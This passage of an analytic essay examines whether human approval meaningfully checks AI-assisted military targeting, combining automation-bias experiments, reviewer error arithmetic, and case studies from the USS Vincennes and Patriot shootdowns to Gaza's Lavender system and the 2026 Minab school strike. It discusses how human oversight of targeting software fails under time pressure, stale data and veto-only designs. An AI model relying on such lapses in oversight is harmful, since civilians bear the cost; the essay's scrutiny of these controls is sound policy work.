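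More senior officers also express conditional trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, which varied the features of the imagined system. The officers trusted the system more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a major power.

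Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers hold sensible opinions about when to trust AI, but holding such opinions did not stop the pilots from shutting down a healthy engine.

### When review makes the results worse

A reviewer can err by approving a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 strike recommendations and 10% of them are wrong. An officer who approves everything lets through 100 wrong strikes. A more careful officer catches 60% of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 10% of the right ones. The second officer lets through 40 wrong strikes and rejects 90 right recommendations, making 130 mistakes in total compared with the first officer's 100.

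If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects, then:

team error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the reviewer catches more errors than they create, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. This becomes harder as the system improves. In the table, the same careful officer reviews a system that is wrong only 2% of the time.

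| Out of 1,000 recommendations | System wrong 10% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes if the officer approves everything | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 | 8 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 90 | 98 |
| Total mistakes with review | 130 | 106 |

The officer now makes the results five times worse on a simple count of errors, although that count gives bombing the wrong building the same weight as leaving a rocket store alone for a day. With the first system, the review prevents 60 wrong strikes but causes 90 missed ones, so it is worth having if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed one. With the second, a wrong strike has to be about eight times as bad. Most people would say it is at least that bad when staff can look again at a rejected target the next day, but they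 might not say so when the target is an incoming missile.

The officer would probably catch less than 60% of a better system's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If the catch rate fell to 30% with the better system, the officer would catch only six mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and a wrong strike would have to be about 16 times as bad as a missed one for the review to be worthwhile. A better system can still leave fewer wrong strikes, here 14 instead of 40, but the reviewer contributes less as the system improves.

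In some jobs people do more harm than good by intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots being catapulted off aircraft carriers. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn, a co-author of both aircraft-identification studies, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The launch is a good example of this, but unlike most strike decisions, it is a repetitive task with one correct outcome, which engineers can test thousands of times.

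The same arithmetic helps to explain a more general finding. Lushenko cites a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people and AI working together do worse than the better of the two would do alone. This can easily happen when the AI is better than the person, because the person can't reliably tell which recommendations to reject and so rejects good ones along with bad. The team can do better than both its members only if most of the recommendations the person rejects are mistakes, which usually requires the person to know something that the AI does not.

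Skitka's students came very close to this dividing line. The computer was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88. Students who had the computer averaged 88.67, less than one event better. They corrected for nearly half of its failures, but their errors on about 6% of the events it got right almost cancelled out that gain.

People working with an AI can still do much better than people working alone. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with an AI's help, though automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. An armed force could find a similar improvement when its officers use software, but that wouldn't show that the officers' review was working. The force would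 also have to measure how well the software does without them.

### Which remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the evidence on them is mixed. More detail removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to accept the software's recommendations, but that addresses aversion rather than bias. On bias, *What is Human in Judgment?* relies on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs push people to question an output and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. BrainFacts reports a similar result from research on hiring, where people relied on the software less blindly when it rated candidates on several factors than when it gave one overall score. For the railway shed, this would mean replacing 0.94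 with separate entries for the lorries, the intercepted signals and the age of the images, each of which an analyst could look up.

Another common proposal is to have people decide before they see the advice. Horowitz and Kahn, the West Point experiment and Holbrook and colleagues all had participants do this, and Holbrook's participants still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. Deciding first is therefore not enough by itself. It may help somewhat, but these experiments cannot show whether it does, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording the first answer would also let investigators see afterwards how often the software changed an officer's mind and whether the change was for the better.

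A third approach makes people think harder before they accept an answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others on "cognitive forcing functions", which reduced over-reliance on AI when people were planning healthy meals. Such a design might make users deliberate before the advice appears, or show the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues think this might also work for life-and-death decisions, but the evidence they cite comes from meal planning. An analyst preparing a target file the day before could use a compulsory pause, but a commander with ninety seconds to decide could not.

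Telling people that they are responsible seems to do little to help them catch a system's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers simulated flights with failures in an airline-type cockpit, and found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may only be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. The hiring research also found that reminding people of their responsibility for the final decision did not help. Both results cast some doubt on policies that assume an officer will check each strike because they have been named as responsible for it.

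People required to give written reasons may also misremember what they saw. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, some remembered confirming signs that had not been there. An officer could likewise sincerely write that the imagery supported a strike without having looked at it properly. It would be more useful for the officer to record which image they opened and what in it would have been evidence against the strike, because someone else can check that record.

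Training has produced the most encouraging results, but the evidence that it works is the weakest. The West Point cadets, who study AI, did well, and Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more AI background made better use of advice, but neither study assigned people to training at random. Skitka told Aviation Today that pointing out likely errors during training was the most immediate step available, and that there were no quick and easy answers.

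A proper test would teach half of a group of analysts how their particular system fails, then compare how the two halves handle recommendations that include known mistakes. Armed forces could run such tests in exercises they already hold by planting false targets among the real ones. They would need to count the good recommendations that staff reject as well as the bad ones they approve, and to include some dangers that the software fails to flag. They would also need to avoid announcing the test, since people who know there are mistakes to find will look for them.

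## What happened when human approval failed in war?

Experiments cannot reproduce a real war, so the other main evidence comes from investigations of actual attacks. Four cases have attracted the most attention: the USS *Vincennes* in 1988, the Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003, Israel's targeting software in Gaza, and the strike on a school in Minab in 2026. These cases cannot show how often human approval fails, because when an officer rejects a bad target there is no attack to investigate. The evidence also differs greatly between cases. Investigators of the *Vincennes* had second-by-second recordings of what the ship's computers displayed, whereas most public information about Gaza and Minab comes from anonymous officials.

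### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The aircraft had been approaching the ship over the Persian Gulf, and the ship's captain, William Rogers, believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's recordings show the aircraft climbing continuously inside its assigned air corridor and answering the ship's electronic challenges only with a code of the kind civil aircraft use. But Rogers's staff told him that it was a descending F-14.

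The first mistake involved the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges, which prompt an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. A crewman pointed his IFF console at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The console did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military code appeared, possibly from an aircraft on the ground there, and he reported the airliner as an F-14. The main system never recorded that code for the airliner.

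The second mistake came in the last minute. Another crewman kept reporting that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed these reports on without checking the console directly in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

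Rogers himself had little chance to notice. The large screens he watched could not show altitude in real time. His ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had sent loose equipment flying. He knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, that intelligence staff expected trouble over the holiday weekend, and that the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. He had planned to fire when it came within 20 miles, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft.

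Investigators never fully explained the false reports of a descent. They suggested that the crewman had confused range with altitude, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, argues instead that Rogers asked about the airliner by its old track number, 4474, after the computers had changed it to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. On this account, the answer he received described the jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft would have shared the number 4131, but that finding does not rule out the possibility that Rogers used the old number. *The Vicennes incident*, an academic paper, also examines whether such a mix-up contributed.

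Senior officers disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this because a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on his combat system alone. Its data would have given him reasons to doubt that he was under attack, but could not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, because the system could not identify aircraft types.

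Commander David Carlson, captain of the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw the aircraft climbing gradually, detected no signals from a fighter's radar, and judged it to be civilian. According to Cox, he did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. Aegis did provide better data, but the *Vincennes* crew was not using them.

The inquiry found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist still sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not making sure his information was accurate, but the defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He also recommended that designers consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Cox adds that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters, a detail missing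 from the first public version of the report, and that Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22 March 2003, a crew in Kuwait saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They got no reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and fired in self-defence, hitting a British Tornado that was returning to its base.

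The battery's crew had followed their rules, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), but the British inquiry found several problems with the battery and the aircraft. The programmed definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

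The crew used the IFF challenge to check the computer's classification, but the computer had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check was not independent. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this led to the second loss. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending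 only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found an American F/A-18 instead of a missile and destroyed it.

This authority gate had a serious design fault, because the same command both prepared the launchers and approved the shot. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate approval step would have let him prepare the launchers without firing.

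The two mistakes were rare relative to the number of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted about 41,000 flights and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. Two wrongly destroyed aircraft is about one per 20,000 flights. But American Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, so 18% of those engagements hit friendly aircraft. As in the invented district of civilians and combatants, harmless cases vastly outnumbered real threats. The Board judged that the automatic operating style suited heavy missile attacks, which these crews were not facing.

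Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the causes to decisions made long before the war. Tests had repeatedly shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Instructors drilled crews in routines and gave them little practice in judging unclear cases. After the apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the organisation encouraged its soldiers to trust the system without question. In 1992, Hawley warned colleagues about the dangers of the automatic mode.

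US Central Command's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, an army board found that the battalion officer had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended reprimanding him. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias. The officer did make a mistake, but he also fits Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone, because other people had chosen the mode and the training and decided what the order meant.

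The Air Force afterwards took over the authority to approve Patriot launches. The Army began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened their training. He considered an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used at least two kinds of targeting software in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, while Lavender reportedly helps identify people as members of armed groups. *'A mass assassination factory'* (Abraham, 2023), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, described how the Gospel helped intelligence staff propose targets much faster than before. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said it produced 100 targets a day, compared with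 about 50 a year in the past.

The most serious allegations came in April 2024, when Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the same two outlets. Six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for it described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Commanders approved general use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas.

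One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have few or no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman's name meant that the software had made a mistake, but this check would not catch a civilian man. According to the officers, those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

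The reported 10% error rate is more useful than the "90% accurate" label discussed earlier because it describes the people the software marked. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked, though nobody has established how many people the military attacked because of Lavender. The share who were unlawful targets could be higher than 10%, because a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a fighter.

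Two thresholds were policy decisions made by people, not by the software. One was the rating at which a person counted as a militant, and a lower cutoff produced more targets. The other was the number of civilians a strike could put at risk, which commanders decided. The officers said that in the early weeks the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and that on several occasions commanders accepted more than 100 for a senior one.

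The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants makes a kind of prediction. The disagreement about how targets were checked is more substantial, but the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing practice, so the two accounts could both be accurate if some units ignored the rules.

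A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, reported that staff had normally needed other intelligence to corroborate Lavender's predictions, but that the military relaxed this requirement when the war began. If some units still looked for corroboration, the 20-second check was not universal. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced civilian harm.

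That same month, the *New York Times* reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports the allegation about casualty limits and suggests that commanders were more responsible than software for the risk to civilians. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it followed the law. *The Guardian* also published the Lavender allegations in April, but it drew on the same six officers, so its report is not independent confirmation. None of these accounts identifies anyone the military punished for a wrong target that Lavender had marked.

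### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while a UN mission later counted 157. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 of the dead were children.

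The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the watchtowers had gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Associated Press (2026) attributes the attack to at least one American missile, based on videos, public records and interviews.

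The explanations for the strike come mainly from anonymous officials and people briefed on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to the *New York Times*, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had labelled the building as military when it passed the information to Central Command. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report of American coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the *Los Angeles Times*.

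Three other sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. But officials quoted in the September coverage said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the Maven Smart System and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

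These accounts are hard to reconcile. If staff overrode the software's warnings, they were not trusting it too much. The reports may concern different programs, or different teams, one that saw the warnings and another that assumed no warning meant no problem. An alert that a file is old is also different from an alert that a base has become a school. Only the full inquiry could establish which explanation is right.

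Maven's role in choosing the school is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is likely, because Maven sends strike requests to people for approval, but his statement does not establish what the person saw or checked.

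Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that the company has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right about what its contract required. But if users expected the software to find old data and Palantir did not consider that its responsibility, each side could have left the checking to the other.

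Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI was involved. No public evidence connects Claude to the choice of the school.

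Headlines disagree about whether to blame people or machines. Erfan's newsletter says the Pentagon blamed AI, although the investigation it summarises also lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues the opposite, citing its own sources. It notes that human reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with earlier ones. This weakens the case that AI was the original cause, but it also means that human approval alone would not have protected the school.

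At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning fits what officials have described at Minab, but it was an argument about AI targeting in general, not a finding about the strike.

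Nobody has been publicly held accountable for the attack. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure and later promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Yet some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

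### Comparing the causes

People also choose the wrong target without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

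Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting machines make the decision. His account is a reason to compare AI-assisted targeting with real officers, who make mistakes. It also shows how several people can make the same mistake, because soldiers who expect an enemy are more likely to see one, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

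In the cases involving computers, better information usually existed, but it did not reach the person approving the attack, or that person had no time to use it.

| Case | Where better information was | Time to decide | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | On consoles a few feet from the captain | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Nobody; the defense secretary had the one letter of censure withdrawn |
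| Patriot, Tornado | With other units that had the wider air picture | About one minute | Nobody; the crew had followed the rules |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | At headquarters, according to the army board | Not published | Board recommended a reprimand for one officer |
| Lavender (alleged) | In the intelligence behind each rating | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Nobody named |
| Minab (reported) | In a 2019 note and in satellite images | Not published | Nobody so far |

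Over-trust is clearest in the Patriot cases, where the Army had trained its crews to believe the system. It may also have contributed at Minab, if staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were current. That would be an error of omission like those of the students in Skitka's study, who missed events that the computer did not flag. Over-trust explains the Gaza allegations less well, because the officers said their superiors knew that about one target in ten was wrong. That would mean those who approved the lists accepted the errors rather than overlooked them.

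Under-trust is harder to identify. In the Minab case, according to CNN's sources, officials ignored correct warnings to recheck old intelligence, and this contributed directly to the strike. The reported reason, however, was expediency rather than doubt about the warnings. On the *Vincennes*, the air-defence adviser relied on his colleagues' word instead of the data, but he had not looked at the data and so had not rejected them. Teaching him to trust Aegis more would have helped only if he had also looked at the console. Distrust of a machine can also prevent a disaster, as it did when a Soviet officer disbelieved a false missile warning in 1983.

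Command policy contributed in every case. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one to coordinate the team, and Crist thought this had removed a check on the reports. Patriot commanders chose the automatic mode, and Israeli commanders chose the casualty limits. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors during software development were central to both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents, though it accepts that human error also played a part. The argument is persuasive for Patriot, whose known faults remained after several upgrades, but less so for the *Vincennes*, where the correct altitude was available at two crew stations.

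If the Gaza accounts are right, human approval there worked roughly as policy required. A clearer display or a better-trained officer would not have changed the permitted number of civilian deaths. The remedy would have to come from the people who set the limits, or from courts and governments able to overrule them.

More time for the same review does not fix stale data. Another minute or another glance might have saved the Tornado and Flight 655 respectively, but an officer could study an old file on Minab for an hour and still see a military building. Someone had to obtain a recent image or find the analyst's note. The enemy's speed cannot explain why nobody did, because the school was a fixed building that had changed years before the war.

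Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using software to look for errors by comparing new images with old ones is sensible, and it could check far more sites than analysts can. But staff might again treat the absence of an alert as clearance, and CNN's sources also described people ignoring alerts they already had. The new checks will therefore help more if they block approval of any target with outdated imagery until someone has examined a recent image.

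## Can human approval keep pace with AI?

AI can propose targets much faster than people can examine a recent image of each one. For planned strikes, whether approval keeps up depends mostly on how many people a force assigns to the work and how long it requires them to spend on each target.

### A thousand targets in a day

Suppose a force wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day, as the United States did at the start of the Iran war, and each target needs review by one person. If each review takes 30 minutes, the total is 500 hours, which would require 42 people working 12-hour shifts. One person could do all the reviews in under six hours if each took 20 seconds.

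| Minimum review per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 90 seconds | 25 hours | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

The number of reviewers needed is the number of targets multiplied by the review time and divided by the length of a shift. Commanders choose all three. One Israeli officer gave a disputed figure of twenty seconds per review for Lavender, and the commander in the scenario from The Cove has ninety seconds. Thirty minutes is arbitrary too, and a building in a crowded town might need far longer. Still, 42 reviewers is a modest number for a force that can supply the crews, mechanics and bombs for 1,000 strikes.

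If the force instead kept a cell of 20 people, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, each target would get about 14 minutes at 1,000 targets a day and less than three at 5,000. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards. Not every processed target is struck, but a person or a system has to discard the rest. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding.

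Adding analysts does not give the commander more time. A commander who personally approves 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, however good the files are. The commander can then either delegate approval to more junior officers or strike fewer targets.

The first day of a war is also a poor guide to the pace of later strikes. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, half of them in the first 24 hours. At the later average of about 340 a day, the same 42 reviewers could spend almost an hour and a half on each target. Staff can also review fixed targets weeks before a war starts, as long as somebody checks them again before the strike.

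### The April 2026 doctrine

Another way to go faster is to let software begin some steps without waiting for a person. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine that provides for this. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg disclosed the change in June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a software company's blog post, quotes the new text as including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

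Amoussou (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the existing procedure a human operator initiates each action, whereas under the new text AI would start some steps under human supervision. The doctrine leaves decisions to use force with the military command. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. A representative of the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the revision came from several years of work and took account of past operations and progress in AI.

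The quoted phrases don't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that commanders will now monitor strikes that AI initiates, with perhaps seconds to veto them. An "action" could mean preparing a fire order, but it could also mean something that harms no one, such as sending a drone to look at the railway shed again or drafting a target file. The official's assurance, however, describes only the tools the Pentagon uses now, not what the doctrine would allow later.

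The public can read only the 2018 edition. Human Rights Watch wants states to explain in their doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians when they use AI. The new American text reportedly includes material on reducing civilian harm and a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but outsiders cannot check how much either requires.

In the same month, President Trump told *Time* magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, saying "I wouldn't allow AI to do it" (Good Morning America, 2026). On 5 June he ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The promise and the order are compatible, because a person can approve a strike even if software started every step that led to it.

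### When there is no time to ask

Extra reviewers let a headquarters handle more targets in a day, but they do not make any single review faster, so they do not help when a missile is seconds away from a ship. In that case, even people who want stricter laws accept weapons that fire automatically under human supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee people time to decide, but would exempt defences that cannot tolerate any delay.

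The group's own example is less clear. The group says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute, which is long enough for a second source of information to help.

Jamming poses a different problem because it can cut the link to the operator and leave a weapon that needs approval useless. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest argument for autonomy, but adds that nobody can recall a drone without that link, so the weapon is most autonomous when its mistakes are hardest to stop.

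Some officers fear that enemies will not wait for human approval. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter for the website Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Such a weapon might well beat a slower one, but it would also shoot at refugees and its owner's troops. A fight between weapons in the field also does not determine how long a headquarters should spend considering a target such as a railway shed.

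cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from a European think tank, argues that Western rules on human control make strategic sense only under certain conditions, and calls for international commitments that states can verify. Verification would be difficult, since the difference between a weapon that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands American special operations forces, can imagine AI determining what to hit, according to SecurityWeek. But he says people must first be confident that it will use violence only where they intend.

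### What happens to the backlog

The effect of a staff shortage depends on whether humans must approve each strike or can only veto it. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes a day, one supervisor is always on duty, and a proper check takes five minutes. The supervisors can check 288 strikes a day. If each strike needs approval, the other 712 wait. If the supervisors can only veto strikes, those 712 go ahead unchecked.

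Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that an enemy can exploit software whose reactions it can predict. Researchers have made an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on it. An enemy who learned what makes a weapon fire could set out decoys or cause it to hit civilians. Software can also fail without an enemy's interference. The group reports that Maven's early image models, which were trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, were of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until developers added images from there. A person might notice either kind of error, but only if they had time to look.

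In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that governments find it easier to affirm human judgment than to make it possible. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive decisions even if the safeguards are tight. Neither source measures how often this happens. In a CNN report carried by KTVZ, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, described the Pentagon's approach as "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

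As one remedy, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The figure draws partly on research into drivers taking over from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people cannot build even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds.

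A five-second minimum would be an improvement for a weapon that would otherwise fire at once. It would not help with planned strikes, because one officer could still legally approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The driving research is also about noticing nearby cars, which is much easier than judging what a lorry is carrying. The group says its minimum is a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it, but an official under pressure could easily treat five seconds as enough.

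Another article in Small Wars Journal suggests a "time test", in which legal reviews set realistic standards for how long a person needs to make a meaningful legal assessment. This is a better idea for decision support because the standard could allow more time for a house than for a tank in a desert. It would also limit the number of strikes. With 42 reviewers and a 30-minute standard, a headquarters could approve about 1,000 a day, and a commander who wanted 2,000 would have to find 42 more reviewers or openly shorten the reviews.

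### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would move most of the human judgment to the start of a mission. They argue that "control" fits autonomous machines badly, because an enemy can attack the radio link an operator needs to watch and interrupt a robot all the time. They prefer mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army and is now used by NATO. A commander explains a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and a subordinate works out how to achieve it. In their proposal, the subordinate can be a machine. They accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust, but think that well-founded confidence in its performance can be enough.

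They credit the term to Devitt, whose 2023 version relied on "advance control directives" that specify what a system may do in a range of situations. These were modelled on medical directives, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The comparison has a weakness because patients accept risks for themselves, while a commander accepts them for whoever is near the target.

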